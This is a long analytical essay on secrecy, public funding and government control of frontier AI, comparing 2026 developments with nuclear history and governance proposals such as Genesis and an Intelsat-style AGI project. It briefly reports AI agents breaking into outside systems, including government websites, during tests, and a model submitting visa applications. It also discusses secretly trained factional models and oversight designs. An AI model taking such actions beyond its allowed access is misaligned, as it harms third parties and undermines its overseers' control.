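In 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders placed on two civilian encryption inventions, one by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and one by a group of private inventors in Seattle. The government withdrew both orders within months, after public protests.

### What secrecy may have prevented

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Mark and Scher suggest the success of the born-secret rule may be indirect. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist or other non-state group possessing one.

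Secrecy probably deserves only part of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1964 Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. Knowing how to design a bomb was evidently not the main obstacle to building one. Plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, and treaties and alliances also discouraged many countries from trying.

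Secrets about how to make bomb material seem to have mattered more. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied designs for uranium centrifuges while working for a Dutch engineering firm. Pakistan used them for its bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Better security at the Dutch firm might have slowed the programmes in all four countries.

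Knowledge may be a larger share of the danger in biology, where the materials are cheap. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details of how researchers had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice the following March after seeing revised papers, though it split 12 to 6 over one of them, and the journals published them in full. That dispute was public and concerned specific results, and the scientists could argue back. The 1946 Act instead made nuclear information secret by default, which gave the AEC a legal basis for withholding things that were merely awkward. But the AEC also kept its reactor accident study from the public for years without classifying it, so narrower rules would not have made the agency candid.

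### A company's redactions

Companies keep secrets too, and no law requires most of them to tell outsiders how their research is going. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave the nonprofit evaluator METR extensive access to internal data. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research, because faster progress leaves less time to find dangers. It examined training metrics and scores for unreleased models, interviewed staff, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

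Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable if faster progress is dangerous, but the cuts also protect a commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

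METR could still publish its main conclusions, report that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Unlike the plutonium patients, the public therefore knew that information was missing. But the arrangement depended on Anthropic's consent, which the company could refuse next time.

A second document also differed between its private and public versions. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already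 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the cuts but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He also backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could demand the company's files because trade secrets are not exempt from subpoenas. Getting classified files from the executive branch is often harder, and members who see them usually cannot tell the public what they contain.

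### The NSA and the AI companies

State and commercial secrecy overlapped in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

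On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. Two people told Reuters that Google had paused as well, and one said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. He also reported that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of how officials had handled the encryption problem.

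The NSA is considering further restrictions. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, describes proposals to require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant results first. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

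Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted that foreign companies would do the research instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". GCHQ's experience supports his prediction. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months when, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The other said that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work, much as the born-secret rule can classify an idea whose author has no clearance.

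The case for a pause is still stronger than the case for most of the secrets in this history. Publishing a working attack before banks and governments have changed their encryption could do immediate harm, and China might steal the work from a company's servers. The government did make the danger public, warning on 2 December that some widely used encryption was weaker than experts had believed and urging everyone to switch to newer standards.

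The two companies replied to the news reports on 5 December in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They defended the research, arguing that finding a flaw early gives defenders time to act, and agreed with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They did not mention the NSA's request or say whether they had paused.

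## Public money in frontier AI in 2026

Private companies build the most capable AI models with money from investors and customers. Governments fund much smaller projects and also buy the companies' products. The US government gained real power over the release of new models during 2026, but almost none of that power came from funding them.

### Genesis and EUROPA

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it through its 17 national laboratories, which include Los Alamos and Livermore. The mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

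The order provided no money. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the department awarded $320 million in December 2025, partly through competitions it had opened in 2024, before the mission existed. Some of the money came from a July 2025 budget law, which had set aside $150 million for the department's work on scientific AI models and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. The administration had also proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by 7%.

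These sums are tiny by the industry's standards. Zuckerman (2026) writes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending hundreds of billions of dollars of investors' money on computers and energy. The December awards would be less than 0.2% of even $200 billion.

In some respects the companies are supporting the government's programme. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that partners had committed more than $800 million to Genesis, over twice the December awards. Much of it was in kind, including computing credits and access to models, so the total depends on how the partners price their own services. The mission's AI agents run on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", according to the department's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*. When a company changes or withdraws one of those models,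 the laboratories will have to adapt.

Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told Congress that "we just have to act like our lives depend on it", arguing that an adversary that adopted AI faster would be a thousand times better at science. He proposed judging the mission by its computing capacity, datasets, the problem-solving ability of its models and whether scientists used them. None of these measures concerns safety, although the models team plans to publish tools for testing how safe and reliable each model is.

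The Department of Energy is paying more attention to openness. In the summer of 2026 it announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model, which anyone will be able to download, run or alter. Its partner is Arcee, a small American company. Universities and companies can offer data and tests for the model, and reviewers assess each offer in five stages, which the department lists as scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness for evaluation, technical integration and final selection. No stage specifically covers whether the material could help somebody cause harm.

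Open weights let outsiders examine a model without permission, which is more transparency than the leading companies offer for their best systems. But the department could not recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous, because others would already have copies. Publishing a genome carried little risk of this kind, but a capable scientific model might help someone design a weapon.

Europe is also supporting an open model. In *Turning strategy into action* (February 2026), the European Commission offered one winner up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year. On 19 June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The model is to cover all 24 official EU languages and have more than 400 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

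The European Commission associates that scale with the world's most advanced systems (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). But a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, which also depends on the training data and how much computing the developer uses. Arcee already had a 400-billion-parameter model when it joined Genesis.

Commission officials have described some of their other AI schemes as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens, who help run a European confederation of AI laboratories, reject the comparison. They credit CERN's success partly to a treaty that has kept its funding stable for decades and protected it from control by any one government or by industry. They did not name EUROPA among the schemes, but a year's computing time does not provide that long-term stability either.

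Both funders can require the models they pay for to be open, as the backers of the Human Genome Project did with sequence data, but neither can use this money to make OpenAI, Anthropic or Google delay a training run. In the 1960s the US government could shape the market for integrated circuits because it bought most of them, whereas frontier AI companies have hundreds of millions of other customers.

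### Shares, votes and dividends

The government could reach frontier AI companies directly by taking shares in them, but its control would depend on the rights attached to the shares. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It has much more control over U.S. Steel through a much smaller investment, a single special share that carries no claim on profits but lets it veto decisions such as closing plants.

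Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake is the only AI proposal that explicitly includes power over companies' decisions. An independent commission would use its voting shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people", as Sanders puts it (quoted in Cameron 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). The plan would also make companies separate their AI businesses from the rest, so the public would own part of Google's AI work, for example, instead of part of its advertising business. The three aims Cameron quotes include votes and dividends but no reserved board seats.

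Even with half the shares, the public might not be able to stop a dangerous project. Shareholders usually elect directors and do not vote on whether to train a model. At OpenAI a nonprofit foundation appoints the board, and at Anthropic a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors. Unless the law overrode these arrangements, the public could own half of either company and be unable to replace its leaders.

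Cameron's main objection is that the government cannot use its shares both to regulate companies and to raise money, because raising money means selling them. This is too strong as a general rule, because a fund can vote its shares while collecting dividends. But Sanders's fund could not sell its shares, and he has promised a dividend of 5% a year, or $350 billion on a $7 trillion holding. If the other shareholders received the same dividend on their half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Technology companies usually pay small dividends, and OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit.

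Trump's version is much vaguer. In June he described a plan under which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), he did not say how large the stakes would be. CNBC had reported that OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, and that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. The returns might go to households. Asked again about a stake in October, Trump told *Time* "I might" and mentioned his other deals. By then his government held stakes in as many as thirty companies.

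In July the *Financial Times* reported that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give the US government 5% of its shares (Moon, 2026). Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately denied this. Neither account mentions special voting rights or board seats. An ordinary 5% holding would be too small to block company decisions, so the public would get a share of the gains but almost no control.

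Zuckerman suspects that the companies want a public fund as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. The history of nuclear power gives this worry some support. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) suppressed an alarming accident study when it needed private reactor owners to succeed, even though it held no shares in them.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, and "soft" versions such as shareholdings and profit-sharing. He thinks officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that competition does this better. To address concerns about wealth or safety, he prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take full ownership of the AI companies. This would at least avoid the weakness of a 5% stake, since a sole owner can order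 the work to stop. But the US government was the sole owner of its nuclear weapons programme, and officials left thousands of bombs without better safeguards for years, though they could have ordered them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A contract dispute provides the clearest recent evidence of what a public customer wants from frontier AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's model, Claude, was soon in use on classified networks. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

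In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to most military uses but would not give up its two limits. Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, but that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces used lawful tools. They gave the company until 27 February to accept the clause.

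Anthropic refused. That day Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. The label threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies, because military contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Hours later OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified use. Altman said its contract kept similar limits, although it allowed all lawful purposes. OpenAI soon tightened the wording on surveillance after public criticism.

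Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's actions later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. By early September a court had struck down the blacklisting, according to *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

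The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that a government answerable to Congress has a better claim than a software company to set the rules for its own army. When Musk reportedly cut satellite coverage during a Ukrainian offensive, a private owner made a military decision that voters could not overturn.

Anthropic's limits were already in the terms when the Pentagon began buying, and officials punished the company for keeping them. A contract worth at most $200 million was too small to force Anthropic to give way, so the government turned to a penalty that could cost the company business elsewhere. This was one dispute under one administration, and another government might have asked for more limits instead of fewer. In this case, though, the private supplier was more cautious than the public buyer, which used its power to push for fewer limits.

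The policy continued after the lawsuit began. On 5 June the White House issued a memorandum on faster adoption of AI for intelligence and warfare, which also tightened supplier accountability, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

### Approving models without paying for them

The government gained more influence over safety through release reviews, which do not require it to be a customer. An executive order that Trump signed in early June asked companies to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials use classified benchmarks to decide which models the scheme covers, so outsiders cannot check those decisions.

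In practice the reviews have become much less voluntary, and the administration has already rejected or pulled back several models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treats the current approach as a de facto licensing system, since a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise it. The government is therefore steering models it does not fund. But its power rests on informal pressure, and there is no published standard that a company or a member of the public could use to challenge a decision.

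Pressure for formal rules grew in September, when companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. No funder had ordered the companies to slow down, and Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month. Private companies can evidently choose caution, but they remain free to abandon these pledges.

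On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force must reconcile members of a sharply divided Cabinet, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

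The SI Force's first action was a response to an accident. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and told companies to report such incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

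On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company must have its own team to monitor the safety of its models and must have hired an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

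The auditors may be hard to find. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the right skills, and that training more may take longer than many policymakers realise. Congressional staff gave a similar reason in 1957 for not separating nuclear regulation from the AEC, which went on both promoting and regulating reactors for another 17 years. The companies will also choose their own auditors, so an auditor that finds too many problems could lose the work.

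Clayton may let the AI industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The nuclear industry did something similar after Three Mile Island, with some success, but its inspectors were backed by a regulator with the legal power to close a plant.

### Three bills in Congress

Three American bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the legal power to block dangerous AI models, regardless of who funded them. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills.

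| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, blocked releases and limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licence before any advanced model's release |
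| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Blocked releases, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. The government would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which matters because a company may use its best model for its own research long before selling it. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew, or how much computing and other resources it put into new models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim points out that this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models did to other people.

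None of the bills would override stricter state laws. That is a change from July, when a supporter of the original FRONTIER Act praised it for replacing a patchwork of fifty state rules, in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Obernolte, a Republican who co-led that version, has not formally joined the new one. Meanwhile, Florida is trying to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

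The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later modifications, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). It placed heavier duties on developers that had spent more on AI over the previous three years. The threshold did not depend on ownership, but the bill defined a developer as an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and it is unclear whether a federal laboratory would count. If Genesis ever trained a model that large, the answer would determine whether the government had to follow its own rules. Until it lost in court in 1984, the Energy Department claimed that ordinary waste law did not apply to its weapons plants.

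The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two earlier AI safety bills, but Democrats will control Congress from January. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed. Most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force, so they would start in July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January.

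## Proposals for a publicly funded frontier AI project

The bills before Congress would regulate whoever builds frontier AI. Other proposals go further and would have governments fund the work, usually on the model of the atomic bomb project, CERN or Intelsat.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for a crash programme to make AI safe. Most later proposals have aimed at building AGI first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, which would work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

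That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). A Lawfare article argued that the Apollo programme was a better model because it drew on more of society.

Aschenbrenner thinks a government project would be safer partly because its commanders would work under laws and courts that have restrained the American state for generations, while a chief executive answers to very few people. He also doubts that companies can keep Chinese spies out, and once a rival has stolen a model, its maker's precautions do little good. Competing companies would have to coordinate before any of them could slow down without falling behind, whereas a single project could "spend some of our lead" on safety.

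The bomb programme supports only part of this. Despite its clear chain of command, Arthur Compton hid the Chicago reactor from the one outsider who could have refused it, and the programme failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner recognises that Congress knew almost nothing about the programme, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. He also admits that he is not confident the government would handle safety competently. The commission's wording is also worrying because the head of a programme created to race would have to justify every delay.

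### Writing caution into the project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* examines how to make a government takeover of AGI development less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the takeover should happen. Under its proposed rules, any technical employee could stop a training run by going to one designated colleague, and longer halts would need approval from more senior people.

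Before each major step, such as starting a training run or using a finished model inside the project, the staff would have to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. A civilian board of technical experts, with powers set in law by Congress, would have to approve the step by a supermajority. Employees who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue for them.

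These rules would have helped in several of the historical cases. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that *Challenger* was unsafe to launch, whereas a safety case would have required the people who wanted to launch to prove that it was safe. The scientists who unanimously opposed the hydrogen bomb could only advise against it, while the new board could refuse approval.

A board with binding powers can still approve the wrong thing, as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did with the Lake Erie reactor because it wanted the nuclear industry to succeed. A board for an AGI project would need members with no stake in the project, but many of the people who understand frontier models would be working for the project. *Safety Features* suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR.

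The report also concludes that nobody may be able to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models before the project is ready to train them, so pauses are likely to be necessary. The president could order a halt, but the board would decide when to resume. A president who had founded the project to beat China might ask Congress to change that rule the first time the board refused to resume.

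### A CERN for AI

The European plan, by Petropoulos and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their political representatives would sit on the governing board and set strategy, and managers would run the laboratory day to day. Two independent expert boards would advise the representatives, one on whether the work still served the institution's mission and the other on building and releasing larger models.

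Outside researchers would do much of the work, while staff in secure facilities would handle anything that could become a weapon. The laboratory would at first publish its models openly. If they became too dangerous for that, it would license them to approved companies, and past a further threshold it would keep the models and sell only their answers. It would publish safety assessments and disclose the abilities of models still in training. A governance plan would set out in advance which new checks would apply once the models reached a given level of danger.

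This would be more open than CERN was about the Large Hadron Collider, and deciding on the triggers early is a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma. But the expert boards have the same weakness as CERN's scientific committee, because they could only advise. The laboratory would also have to improve Europe's competitiveness from its first day, so it would both promote European industry and judge the safety of its own models, a combination that worked badly for the AEC.

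### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a design that would give junior members more power. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, the last four because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

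Votes would be based on investment. The United States would own 52%, the other founders would share 15%, and countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

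If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes, and the 52 held by the United States would be 67.5% of those, just over two-thirds. Washington would then need only the agreement of five other founders to make a major decision, and the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits that requirement. Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, though members would have to agree on a general safety policy by a two-thirds vote.

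The physical safeguards may therefore be stronger than the voting rules. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could access switches that shut down the data centres. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted model, which nobody could unlock without two-thirds of the founders. The proposal leaves open whether one government could use the switches alone. If so, New Zealand could stop the project, which is more control than Britain had over Concorde.

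The hard part would be getting the United States to agree, since it has kept its rockets and GPS out of such arrangements. MacAskill replies that the United States would give up little, because it would keep a majority and gain a monopoly, and that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. He admits that the larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but would accept that in return for the ability to stop and start development.

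Belfield (2024) proposes a looser version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its allies and the companies would begin with a pilot project and invest more only as it succeeded. They would then absorb the remaining private efforts and seek agreements with adversaries.

### Regulated companies open to the world's investors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather governments did not own AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more companies whose shares anyone could buy, including foreign governments, with a single country perhaps able to hold up to 20%. The host government would set safety rules, and could block a product or stop development until the company complied. It would also promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively.

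Bostrom expects this arrangement to calm rivals, who could buy into the project instead of racing it. He also compares how unequally each arrangement would share control and profits, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and 1 when one person has everything. An American state project would score about 0.96 worldwide even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have none. He puts share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal, but less so.

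The nuclear industry gives some support for relying on private owners, since Hausman found no loss of safety after utilities sold their reactors to independent companies, though a regulator oversaw the reactors throughout. Bostrom wants politically powerful people to own shares so that they will defend the company against seizure, but they would also have a reason to resist an expensive safety order. Promises to investors could also make development hard to stop, as the Concorde treaty did, if shareholders could sue over a halt as easily as over a confiscation. Those promises would need a clear exception for safety.

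### Why one leader might slow down

All of these designs could produce a single project far ahead of its rivals, and supporters of public funding argue that only such a leader can stop to fix a problem without being overtaken. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model a version of this argument mathematically. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is *p* = *B* × *P*^β, where *P* is the compute a developer devotes to it, and a developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are *s* = *A* × *S*^α ÷ *p*^θ, where *S* is the compute it devotes to safety. When θ is high, safety becomes much harder as systems become more capable.

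In the model Jensen and colleagues used, the winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, and each developer chooses the spending that is best for it given what the others choose. They found that a government could bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as it liked by making compute cheap enough for one developer and not for the others. Its rivals could then no longer compete, so that developer could stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute on safety.

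Suppose there are two developers and every constant in the formulas equals 1. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and it loses only the prize if it does. A developer's probability of avoiding disaster then equals the share of its compute that it spends on safety. When neither developer can gain by changing its plan, each spends 1/(1 + *q*) of its compute on safety, where *q* is its rival's probability of winning. In an even race, *q* is one-half and both spend two-thirds.

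A subsidy works by lowering *q*. The rival's price divided by the leader's price equals ((1 − *q*²) ÷ (2*q* − *q*²))².

| Leader's price, compared with its rival's | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's safety share | Rival's safety share | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| One quarter | 73% | 79% | 58% | 73% |
| One hundredth | 95% | 95% | 51% | 93% |

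The percentages depend on the simplified constants and are not estimates for real AI. Giving both developers the same discount would change nothing. The rival also becomes more reckless as it falls behind, but this matters little here because it seldom wins. If a losing developer could also cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one in this example would never exceed 50%, however large the subsidy. Jensen and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that a disaster makes every developer lose something besides the prize.

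They also found that when θ is high enough, small subsidies to one developer lower safety, and only much larger ones raise it. Subsidising a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its competitors often lowers safety too. So a government that modestly increased a national champion's funding could get the drawbacks of this policy without the benefit.

A slowdown is also only worthwhile if it reduces risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a single laboratory during the last 18 months before AI outperforms top experts. The laboratory uses 50% of its compute to improve its models, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. Gan assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. If a regulator moved compute from customers to safety early on, customers would lose about two months' worth of services and the risk would fall to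 51%. A starting risk of 25% would fall to 14%. Both starting risks are judgements rather than measurements. A secret state project with few customers would have to take most of the extra safety compute from its own capability research, so it would finish later.

### Would the leader be careful?

In the example, the leader with very cheap compute spends 95% of it on safety. If its rival's plan stayed the same but the leader spent only two-thirds, as it did in an even race, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall back to 67%, and the subsidy would not have reduced the risk. If it spent half, the chance would be 50%, lower than in the even race.

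Jensen and colleagues concede in a footnote that their result depends on the size of the prize staying fixed. If developers want advanced AI sooner for its own sake, even without a rival, the result no longer strictly holds. Governments have often wanted a technology for reasons that remained after the race ended. The Manhattan Project did not slow down once Germany was out of the race, and NASA hurried the Space Shuttle without a rival.

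The evidence is mixed. Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb only after the Soviet atomic test, so losing the lead seems to have sped up the work. Rickover spent his secure funding on safety, but he had made safety his own responsibility. The companies that pledged to slow down in September 2026 did so during a race, and no government had paid them to.

### Power, rivals and outside checks

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded, with little confidence, that merging the Western efforts would probably do more harm than good. The main risk it identifies is the concentration of power. A single project could make a coup easier, because there would be no Western competitor with comparable systems and few independent experts able to discover that somebody had secretly trained a model to serve one faction.

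Aschenbrenner replies that private chief executives would hold the same power with fewer restraints. Forethought accepts that a government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but points out that officials could withdraw that permission, whereas ordinary competition does not depend on permission. The unexplained limits on Ukraine's use of Starshield in 2026 are a reason to take this risk seriously, because legislators could not find out who had ordered them.

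A merger might also speed up the race with China. Pooling Western compute could lengthen the American lead, but China might respond with its own merger, try harder to steal the models or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A project that politicians had sold to voters as a race would also be harder to pause. MacAskill and Bostrom propose giving outsiders a reason not to race. In MacAskill's plan, countries that stayed out of frontier training would get cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Intelsat attracted many countries with a similar offer, though Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union still built a competing network, Intersputnik.

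Supporters of a closed project accept that it would hide a good deal but argue that theft would be worse, because losing the lead would leave no time for caution. *Safety Features* proposes a special inspector general with technical staff to keep some information flowing. The Pentagon's existing inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and those reports become public with sensitive parts removed. Outsiders with clearance have made a difference before, as the Drell panel did with nuclear warheads, but only after a long delay. Secrecy may also fail to protect the lead, as it did at Los Alamos.

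Companies sometimes check each other because they have reasons to look for faults in competitors' models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A merger would remove those reasons. On the other hand, a regulator can watch one project more closely than several, which worked reasonably well for nuclear reactors at a few sites. But a regulator finds it easier to say no when it has an alternative, as NASA did with Starliner.

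### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

No company could have built an atomic bomb in 1942, so the Army did not have to take the work away from anyone. A state AGI project would have to absorb companies that already have the researchers, data centres and customers. *Safety Features* suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial supplies, to take control of enough chips to prevent rival training runs. Lawyers disagree about whether that would work without Congress. In Collingridge's terms, the state would arrive late and lose the advantage of steering early. Bostrom sees it as an advantage of his own plan that it needs fewer changes to the industry.

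A second difference is that a trained model can be copied. Each new bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but a model is a file, so shutting down a project's data centres would not stop copies running elsewhere. The scarce material in AI is the advanced chips needed for training. Belfield points out that many steps in making them have only one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each product on the nuclear export control list. Governments may therefore find it easier to control who trains a frontier model than who enriches uranium, but this control would weaken if training became much cheaper or developers learned to spread it over many small sites. Control over training also would not prevent the use of a stolen model.

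People use frontier AI to write software, tutor children and plan military operations, whereas the atomic bomb had one purpose. Aschenbrenner expects the government to keep the military uses for itself and let companies sell civilian applications later, as happened with jet aircraft and nuclear power. The nuclear precedent is less reassuring than he suggests, because the civilian industry inherited a reactor designed for submarines. A general-purpose model also can't be split into civilian and military parts the way CERN's members separated civilian from military research.

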